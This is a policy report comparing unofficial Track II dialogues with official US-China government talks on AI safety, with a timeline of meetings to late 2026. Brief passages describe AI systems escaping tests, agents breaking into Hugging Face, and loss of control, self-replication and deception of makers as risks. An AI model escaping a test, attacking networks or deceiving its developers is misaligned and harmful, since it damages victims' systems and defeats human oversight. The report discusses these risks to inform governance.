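# Track II versus official channels for sustaining US-China dialogue on AI safety

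## What are official and unofficial dialogues, and what would it mean for one to survive?

People from the United States and China, which are among the leading builders of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), discuss its dangers in official and unofficial dialogues. In official dialogues, serving officials speak for their governments, while unofficial ones bring together scholars, scientists and retired officials who speak only for themselves, often in a third country. In May 2024, government envoys held the first official US-China talks on AI in Geneva. At about the same time, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand for the latest in a series of more detailed and much less noticed discussions, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*.

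Governments can suspend official talks at short notice, sometimes over disputes unrelated to their subject. Organisers and funders of unofficial dialogue often argue that theirs can continue when official talks stop. If they are right, that is important for a technology that changes as fast as AI, although a group can keep meeting without achieving much.

### The tracks and their names

Official dialogue, which diplomats call Track I, takes place between serving officials who speak for their governments. Track II is organised talk about policy between people who do not represent their governments, typically academics, scientists, former officials and staff of research institutes. In Track 1.5, private participants meet with serving officials who attend in a personal capacity. Experts at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a body that Congress founded to work on conflicts abroad,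 stress that neither unofficial form carries the weight of a government-to-government meeting. Participants in unofficial talks cannot bind a state, but they get privacy and some freedom from official talking points.

The terms "Track One" and "Track Two" began as a passing remark. In 1980 Joseph Montville, then a US diplomat, attended a week-long meeting on US-Soviet relations at the Esalen Institute in California. President Carter's administration had responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the previous December partly by halting cultural and educational exchange programmes, which worried most of the forty or so people present. Montville recalls in *Track II Diplomacy* that he told the organisers he supposed his own work was "Track One diplomacy" and theirs was "Track Two". The term reached print in *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, which Montville wrote with the psychiatrist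 William Davidson for the winter issue of the magazine *Foreign Policy* (Davidson and Montville, 1981). They defined track two as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" and assumed that an appeal to goodwill and reasonableness could ease a conflict.

In *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), Montville quoted his fuller 1987 definition, in which he warned that track two is "in no way a substitute" for formal relations between governments. He wanted track two to let other people explore compromises out of public view, to help leaders who have to look strong in front of an enemy.

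The word "diplomacy" has caused confusion ever since. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), Jones called it an unfortunate choice because the participants are hardly ever diplomats, and he doubted that any definition could cover every case. Some participants have no connection with official life, some are very close to their governments, and some are officials "acting in their private capacity". Organisers also have a legal reason to be careful with the word. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for a US citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence it in a dispute with the United States.

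In practice, Track 1.5 and Track II overlap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, cites as an example of Track 1.5 its dialogue with Chinese counterparts on nuclear issues, which included think-tank experts, retired officials, and serving government and military officials. The group that met in Thailand calls itself Track II, but one of its American members told DefenseScoop that "a Chinese official" proposed a safety level of 75%, possibly as a joke, during an argument over acceptable error rates. If that official was still serving, the session was Track 1.5 by the strict definition.

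### One dialogue from grant to debriefing

Enough is public about the Thailand group to follow a dialogue of this kind through its stages, starting with funding. An institution that funds, hosts or organises an unofficial dialogue is called its convener. The Thailand group had two, INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a paper from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, lists a grant of €115,000 for one of their sessions, on AI and biological risks. In the charity's experience, a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, which covers a week of hotel and conference rooms and the briefings before and after. The organisers and participants it interviewed repeatedly said that the real progress happens at the bar, so the charity defends spending on comfortable hotels, business-class flights and, where the culture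 allows, free drinks.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers to seek funding from foundations with no strong party ties and no reputation as hawks or doves, so that neither country can dismiss the event as biased.

Each side then assembles its participants. The Americans in the Thailand group included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who joined around 2020, soon after leaving the service. Retired officials are useful partly because their former colleagues still take their calls. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections than the Americans on average, since the Chinese state exerts more influence over universities and companies. These connections may limit what Chinese participants can say, and they affect how the Americans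 should interpret it. They also make the Chinese participants worth talking to, because closeness to government gives a dialogue more influence, though it also makes it less independent.

Before leaving for Thailand, the American team went over its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices. Meeting in a third country is common advice, and Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both powers.

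Meetings of this type often run under a non-attribution rule. The best-known version comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Participants may use whatever they learn, but they may not reveal who said it, who else attended, or where any of these people work. A scientist can therefore report that someone suggested a joint testing standard, but not who suggested it. Guest and colleagues recommend the rule for AI safety dialogues because it lets people speak freely, but concede that it weakens accountability. They are less sure whether organisers should hide the guest list from the public, and they think hiding it from governments is neither possible nor desirable.

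Founders Pledge found that in formal sessions, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the Party line, but that they talk more candidly on the side. Participants also spend a good deal of time defining terms. Shanahan recalled that the two delegations talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions; the Chinese term for what the Americans called a "system" was translated as "platform". The group then moved on to the testing and evaluation of military AI, and the Americans went to Thailand hoping to finalise a set of proposed standards.

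After the meetings, participants brief their governments. The American team had planned a second round of meetings with officials, while one participant described debriefing old colleagues over a beer and hoping that the Chinese side did the same. Founders Pledge reports that each side expects the other to brief its government even when no serving official has attended. A former senior US official in the group assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind, because a report sent through intelligence channels would arrive sooner.

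### The risks under discussion

The dialogues address several dangers. One is loss of human control, in which an advanced system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they cannot correct it. Guest and colleagues wrote their advice for dialogues on this problem. Another is misuse. AI could help an attacker find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks faster than defenders can repair them, or help someone make a biological weapon. The Thailand group worried in particular about language models used with biological design tools, which are programs that propose new proteins or compounds. A third is military use. Shanahan named autonomous weapons and nuclear command and control, the arrangements by which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons, where a machine's error could leave very little time to correct it.

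A tabletop exercise in the same dialogue suggests why a break in contact could matter. In the exercise, one imaginary country's weapon hit another's aircraft and killed the pilot, and the first country insisted that an algorithm had malfunctioned. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe this in a tense relationship. The explanation would be credible only if the two militaries had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and on showing each other how they test their systems. That work is slow and requires people from both sides to meet. Guest and colleagues point out a less dramatic risk, which is that American and Chinese developers might each skip precautions because they expect the other side to skip them. Both risks are hypothetical, and the first comes from a game, but neither requires an unusual chain of events.

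### Exchange is a different activity

Scientific and cultural exchange covers joint research, study abroad, visits and arts programmes whose purpose is not to discuss policy. People have confused it with Track II from the start. The 1981 article gave scientific and cultural exchanges as examples of the second track, and Johnny Walsh of USIP observes that academic exchanges that have always taken place are now often called Track II. Waging Nonviolence's *Track II Diplomacy* (2024) draws a more useful boundary. It excludes academic conferences, and it also excludes secret "back channels" between government representatives, which on this view are official dialogue.

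The distinction between scientific exchanges and policy dialogues matters because people claim that both are durable. American Diplomacy's *How U.S.-Soviet Scientific and Technical Exchanges Helped End the Cold War* (2019) credits exchanges between scientists and technical experts with making communication possible when relations between the superpowers were deadlocked, and treats them as critical to the main arms control treaties. Even if that is correct, policy dialogues may not be equally durable. A research partnership needs visas, equipment, long-term grants and often an agreement between governments, whereas a three-day meeting of twenty people needs little more than a hotel. The test of success also differs, since two physics laboratories can publish together for a decade and succeed without influencing policy.

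Montville's example from 1980 supports the case for independence. The Carter administration halted exchange programmes, but Esalen's organisers, who had never asked for official approval, went on to build their own. However, this is a single episode, described by a participant who believed in the work.

### The claim and how to test it

This report tests the claim that unofficial exchanges survive political shocks better than government dialogues because the state does not run them. A political shock is a sudden event, such as a military incident or a sanctions decision, that is unrelated to the dialogue's subject but damages relations between the two states.

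Unofficial meetings could last longer than official ones even if the explanation given for this is wrong. They might last longer because they are small, cheap and little noticed. They might also last because both governments find them useful and choose to leave them alone, in which case the dialogue depends on permission that either government can withdraw.

Jennifer Staats of USIP argues that when official talks break down, a Track 1.5 dialogue lets policymakers keep sharing views in private. Founders Pledge describes unofficial dialogue as a hedge against elections. In its example, a US president who favours talks loses office to one who does not. The unofficial group keeps meeting for four years, perhaps joined by some of the officials who lost their jobs, so the next government does not have to start from nothing. The charity says such dialogues can work this way but does not claim to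 have proved that they do, and it admits that some administrations might make Track II with China difficult to hold at all. Founders Pledge pays for these meetings and USIP's experts have taken part in them, so both have reasons to favour the format. Neither counts how many meetings were held or missed after a crisis.

A dialogue's survival can be measured by its continuity, substance and transfer. Continuity is whether the dialogue keeps meeting after a shock, judged by the number of cancelled meetings and the length of the gap. It is the easiest of the three to check. Substance is whether the participants still have expertise and still discuss the hard questions. The evidence for this is in attendance lists and agendas, which conveners do not always publish. Transfer is whether ideas or information from an unofficial dialogue enter into government decisions. USIP's experts list confidential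 briefings, memos, speeches and newspaper articles among the routes.

Transfer is difficult to establish because the non-attribution rule hides where ideas came from and participants have a strong incentive to claim credit. One member of the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the agreed results of the November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi without earlier Track II work to make officials comfortable with the subject. That may well be true, but one would expect a participant to think so, and Founders Pledge itself cautions that self-promotion makes such claims hard to evaluate.

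Different measures of a dialogue's survival can give very different results, as an invented case shows. Suppose an American university and a Chinese institute have held a dialogue on military AI twice a year since 2021, with weapons engineers, machine-learning researchers and a retired general or two among the participants. In March, a fatal collision at sea leads the two governments to suspend their official AI talks. The unofficial group still meets as planned in June and December. But the Chinese engineers' employer refuses them leave to travel, the American general stays home for fear of a hostile congressional hearing, and lecturers in international relations take their places. The conveners drop nuclear command from the agenda as too sensitive and spend two days on ethical principles that everyone present accepted years ago. The American convener asks for the usual State Department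 meeting and gets no answer, and nobody opens the Chinese convener's report. The official talks resume in October, after a seven-month gap, with the same delegations and nuclear command still on the agenda. The unofficial dialogue has missed no meetings, but it has lost key participants, the topic of nuclear command and its audience in both governments.

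## What has happened to the official US-China talks on AI?

As far as the public record shows, the United States and China have held only one official meeting devoted entirely to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Senior officials next held formal talks on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations. Presidents Biden and Xi first agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Since then, the talks have depended heavily on whether the two countries' presidents wanted them.

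### Geneva and Lima

US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The State Department and the National Security Council jointly led the American side. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers from these choices that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI, while Beijing seemed to regard the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

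The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global rules, which the United States did not endorse. Both governments called the talks constructive and signalled that they wanted to continue, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. Geopolitechs had reported an agreement to hold a second round, but none followed.

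In November 2024, Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in 2026 before the talks resumed, described this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting with producing it. That may overstate the meeting's role, since unofficial groups had already worked on the same question.

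The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves open how far AI may enter the rest of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI there unrealistic. He would like the two governments to build on the statement with detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks, according to aisafetychina.

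The Geneva channel ended after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, as did the State Department envoy's post that had helped to run it. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and security officials ran the channel, and no institution behind them could both test advanced AI models and act on the results. Better staffing probably would not have saved the channel, because a president who does not want a meeting can refuse to send engineers as well as diplomats. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks and much more concerned with chips and computing power.

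### The return to talks in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at that point, and US officials gave their account in television interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it hard to agree on them with a competitor.

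Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, aisafetychina reported, but they took about eighteen to begin. In early September, two people with knowledge of the planning told Reuters that the governments were preparing AI-only talks for the middle of the month, with Bessent leading the US side. The Treasury denied planning any meeting. According to the Reuters report, published in The Korea Times as *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information. Chinese officials saw the talks as a major result to have ready for the presidents' next summit, though they had apparently not settled who would lead their side.

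No later report confirms that this separate session took place. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng during trade consultations in New York on 20 September, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). Bessent told journalists that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. iFeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) summarised an interview in which, by the next day, he was describing a hotline for such incidents as agreed.

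Whether New York counts as a dedicated AI meeting is a matter of judgement. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in China Daily, led with the AI discussions. Both governments later spoke of a "next" round, which implies that they counted this one. However, trade negotiators led the talks, and they had come to New York mainly to discuss trade.

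### The September agreement

Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. Late on 25 September the White House released a fact sheet on the results, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarised. The two countries would create a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", with the next meeting by November. They would also set up an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn the other of a serious event involving AI.

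China confirmed the agreement on 26 September. The two governments' accounts match on substance but differ on terminology. According to a Reuters summary quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), both sides agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November and a communication channel. In the American text, both presidents adopt the term "super intelligence". Beijing, according to Reuters, said it valued Washington's use of the term but called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. In November Xi was still referring to artificial intelligence. Since Trump uses the new term for AI in general, the difference probably does not alter what the talks cover. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

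The two sides have agreed to establish an incident channel, but the public record up to early December shows no staff, thresholds or procedures for it. The White House text does not explain how the channel will operate, which agencies will run it or what sort of incident would justify using it, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) pointed out. Nor does it give a starting date or list the information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

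These details will decide whether the channel is useful. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escapes from a test at an American company and shuts down a Chinese hospital's network. The company would have to notice and tell the US government. Officials would then have to judge whether the event is serious enough to report, find the right person in Beijing and decide how much they can reveal without exposing secrets. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that both governments would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for warning each other. He also thought the channel would need its own technical staff.

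A case from July 2026 suggests that the first step, finding out whose AI is responsible, could be the slowest. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A hotline between governments could not have carried that warning before then. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had a week to form its own theory about who had attacked it and why.

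Analysts disagree about how much to expect. Sun told The Straits Times that the two sides need only recognise that both are vulnerable to set up a notification system, and do not have to trust each other first. Named contacts and a shared way of classifying incidents would help establish the facts early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agreed that such a system was readily achievable, but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively. His doubt is reasonable, given China's record of not answering existing hotlines in a crisis.

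### Shenzhen

The next chance to fill in the details came in November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said beforehand that the meeting there would advance the SI Dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

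Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, while the US government had published nothing when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. According to the Xinhua version in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control.

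No published report describes a separate session of the SI Dialogue that month, in Shenzhen or elsewhere. Officials may have met privately on the sidelines of the summit. But China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments would probably have announced an AI round too, since both had publicly promised one, so the presidents' conversation most likely replaced it.

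That conversation may have produced a second understanding on military AI. Back in Washington on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xi's published remarks about human control are compatible with such an agreement but do not mention the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

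Bessent's wording also leaves the agreement's scope unclear. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, under which a person must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A rule about any military decision would cover a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, but a rule about major operations would not cover that gun or most of the autonomous weapons the two militaries might actually use. Unlike the Lima statement, which is narrower but in writing, this agreement has no text, so nobody outside the room can tell which rule the presidents had in mind or whether Xi would describe it the same way.

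The two presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported in early December that Trump had told Fox News Xi would attend. Early reports of the plans do not mention an AI session.

### Quarrels that did not stop the talks

The 2026 talks have been vague, but they have continued through some serious disputes. One concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one. The Korea Times reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI in June of copying an Anthropic model this way. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with their government's knowledge. China called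 the accusation groundless, but He Lifeng still met Bessent in New York twelve days later.

The other dispute is over chips. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's department wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, therefore also oversaw part of the campaign that most angers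 China.

The presidents' backing explains much of this resilience. In 2025, chip controls already dominated US-China dealings on AI, Washington had little interest in safety talks, and none took place. In 2026 the quarrels grew worse, but both presidents wanted to meet, and officials kept the subject on the agenda. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two sides should constructively manage disagreements they cannot resolve at once. Trump said on the day of the chip rule that he did not want to "insult China" just before his visit.

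However, both sides may be backing the talks on AI safety simply because of their larger interests in trade. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and each can hurt the other, China by withholding rare earths and the United States by withholding chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing needed to stop a spiral of export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. Backing the talks has also been easy so far, since neither government has had to give up a weapon, slow a company down or open a laboratory to inspectors.

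Support from the top can also disappear quickly. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but that assurance covers only their time in office, and Trump has two years left. The Geneva channel had the same kind of support, and it ended when the previous president left.

The disputes of 2026 were also mostly about AI itself. The revived talks have not yet faced a harder test, such as a collision at sea or a crisis over Taiwan. The closest they came was a spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the scandal.

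### Who leads, and who can test a model

Both presidents support the talks, but the people in charge of them lack expertise in AI. Bessent runs the US Treasury, and He Lifeng oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States. Asia Society describes a general "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can evaluate advanced models have little power and those in power lack the knowledge to evaluate them.

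In the United States, most of the expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it test their models, but it cannot block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence and considerable skill, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for talks with China. The Energy Department and its national laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Treasury, which leads the dialogue, has few staff working on the subject and little experience with it.

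A presidential order of June 2026 set up a classified process for judging how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks, and it encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Participation is voluntary. The order also deals mainly with cyber risks, so it offers little help if Chinese officials want to discuss loss of control over AI.

China divides the work among even more bodies. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, handles algorithms and online content, while the industry ministry sets technical standards and the planning commission directs investment. The police, the intelligence service and the army each handle some of the security questions. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the others. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities,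 laboratories and think tanks, is a possible counterpart to CAISI. But it is not a government agency, and it does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

If CAISI wanted to compare test results with a Chinese partner, someone in Beijing would have to decide which laboratory could answer, and that laboratory would need permission to share its findings. Even a basic request can cause suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot judge a system's safety without access to it, which can easily sound in Washington like a demand for American technology. Asia Society suggests starting with nuclear, biological and chemical misuse of AI, because both governments have listed these dangers in official documents and neither wants such capabilities to spread to third parties.

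The diagnosis convincingly explains why the talks have produced so little detail. Reuters had reported that Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might join the September talks, but accounts of the New York meeting name only Bessent, Greer and He. An incident channel needs engineers who can tell a malfunction from an attack, and no public report mentions any at the talks. However, CAISI's troubles suggest that technical staff would not make a dialogue independent of politics, because they too depend on the White House to keep them in place.

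### How long the gap was, and why

The gap between the Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024 and the New York meeting on 20 September 2026 was 859 days, or a little over two years and four months. This is the fairer measure, because both governments treated New York as part of the dialogue. If only meetings devoted entirely to AI are counted, the gap was still open in early December 2026, after more than thirty months. The 859 days divide into three periods.

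| Period | Length | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva meeting to Trump's inauguration, 20 January 2025 | 251 days | Both sides had signalled interest in continuing, but no second round took place |
| Inauguration to the end of the Beijing summit, 15 May 2026 | 480 days | The new administration showed little interest in AI safety talks |
| Beijing summit to the New York meeting | 128 days | The presidents had agreed to talk, but officials had not settled the date, agenda or participants |

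More than half of the gap therefore came from a change of administration and priorities in Washington. The cause of the first eight months is less clear, though an approaching election and a disagreement over chips may both have contributed.

aisafetychina calls the interval a "two year freeze", which makes it sound as though somebody decided to stop. There is no sign that either government suspended the AI talks in response to a crisis, or cancelled a session that already had a date. The Geneva channel had no fixed timetable, so it could lapse without anyone having to call it off. An unofficial dialogue that kept meeting through 2025 would have outlasted a loss of interest in Washington, which is an easier thing to survive than a political shock.

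## Did the unofficial AI dialogues keep meeting when official talks stopped?

At least one did. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing held five rounds of their dialogue on AI and national security in the 859 days between the official meetings in Geneva and New York. Other groups also met during that time, but most publish too little to show whether they ever missed a meeting. Outsiders can't say with confidence how the dialogues fared in the sharper crises of 2022 and 2023, because there were no official AI talks to compare them with and the best-documented dialogue has a gap in its record for that period.

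### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings' foreign policy programme and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) convene the dialogue. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings, launched the project in 2019. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and Australia's Minderoo Foundation, have funded it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

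A round usually lasts a day or two. CISS reported more than 20 participants in the online session of October 2021 (CISS, 2021) and more than 40 in Munich in February 2026 (CISS, 2026). The Americans have included Colin Kahl, a Pentagon under secretary in the Biden administration who later headed the US team; Tucker Hamilton, who once ran AI testing for the US Air Force; and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic. The Chinese team has had two retired senior colonels, a professor of military law and a specialist in human-computer interaction. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names them and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Zhu Qichao, who has led the project on the Chinese side, works at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology.

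Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two think tanks kept both governments informed by inviting official observers and sending summary reports to government departments. Xiao Qian is deputy director of CISS and has chaired some of the sessions. Rounds attended by official observers come close to Track 1.5, although both conveners call the series Track II.

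The teams first met in Beijing in October 2019 and then in Munich in February 2020. The next four rounds took place online. CISS (2022) gives dates for all six, but the date of the third is uncertain. A notice written within days of the event (CISS, 2020) put it on 26 and 27 October 2020, while later notices give 31 October. Since September 2023 the teams have met in person in Milan, Bali, Venice and Dubai, and three more times in Munich. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

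In the early rounds, the teams discussed how weapons that use AI identify targets, what data they learn from and whether they can comply with international law. Few real cases of military AI were available to study, so the teams invented scenarios, including autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean and large language models that advise commanders in battle. At the sixth round, in April 2022, they used such scenarios to look for rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They concluded that they had to agree on those rules before discussing confidence-building measures, the practical steps rivals take to reassure each other. CISS (2023) reported that in Milan they discussed swarms of different kinds of drones and ways to keep commanders from relying too heavily on algorithms.

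From late 2024, the agenda moved towards the most advanced AI systems. The Venice round opened with the risks of these systems, according to CISS (2024). CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) describes the February 2025 round in Munich, where the teams ran a simulation of AI in military command and tried to sort AI risks into tiers by severity. In Dubai that November, they worked on what each side means by "loss of control" and on the threat from non-state actors.

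### The glossary and the nuclear question

The project's main published product is a set of definitions. According to CISS, the seventh round created a working group on terminology, which first met by video on 10 August (almost certainly in 2023). The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with 25 on both lists.

Accounts differ on what the teams then agreed about these 25 terms. Xiao and Zhu describe a consensus on them, and CISS wrote in its interim report that the two sides had interpreted them jointly. However, in a notice of the working group's second meeting, CISS (2023) called them "overlapping entries" whose interpretation the experts would continue to discuss. The consensus was probably about which terms needed defining, as the Brookings account of the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, also suggests. There the teams took up the first six terms, including "autonomous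 weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction", and compared the definitions that their own governments had published, without looking for shared ones.

In September 2023 the working group still intended to release a joint glossary, but each side published its own instead. Brookings published the American one, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The Chinese one, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), begins with the word "weapon", which it divides into offensive and defensive kinds. At the Munich round of February 2025, the teams moved on to the vocabulary of AI risk. They proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). These are probably the nine terms that Brookings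 added a month later.

Parallel glossaries are less impressive than a joint one, but they may be more useful to a negotiator, who can see where the two governments' language differs before either has to change it. One difference the teams did not resolve is how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. For example, a ship's gun that fires by fixed rules at anything approaching above a certain speed acts without a human but does not learn. A treaty on "autonomous" weapons would cover that gun, but one on "intelligent" weapons might not.

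The teams got further on nuclear weapons. *Laying the groundwork*, which appeared shortly before the Geneva talks of May 2024, reports a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use them and be responsible for it. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle in Lima that November. The order of events does not establish that the experts influenced the presidents, and few people would oppose the principle. In Dubai a year later, the teams started from the Lima statement and discussed other issues involving AI and nuclear weapons, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The notice reports no conclusions.

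### The group that met in Thailand

The series that brought the Thailand group together was already running around 2018, when one of the experts suggested adding AI as a subject, DefenseScoop reported. By about 2020, the participants were drafting a voluntary code of conduct for their militaries' use of autonomous weapons.

The most concrete part of their later testing guidelines concerns accidents. Neither government is likely to invite the other's investigators to examine one of its weapons after it malfunctioned and killed someone. The group therefore tried to write standards for an investigation that each country would run itself but that the other could trust. The investigators would have to find the cause, and the military would have to keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed the fault. The participants had not settled what should count as an accident, which might be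 a death or the loss of anything from a tank to a ship.

The group has published no list of its meetings. The May 2024 session is known because two American participants spoke to a reporter, and they asked DefenseScoop to hold the article until the meeting was over. There is no public record of how many rounds the group has held or whether it ever cancelled one.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

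Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mainly computer scientists, and include Europeans and Canadians as well as Americans and Chinese. The researchers Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Further meetings followed in Beijing in March 2024, Venice that September and Shanghai in July 2025.

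Unlike the Thailand group, IDAIS issues a signed statement after its meetings. The Beijing statement proposed red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers and regulators. The Venice signatories asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. The Shanghai statement called on developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, and on governments to agree on verifiable red lines.

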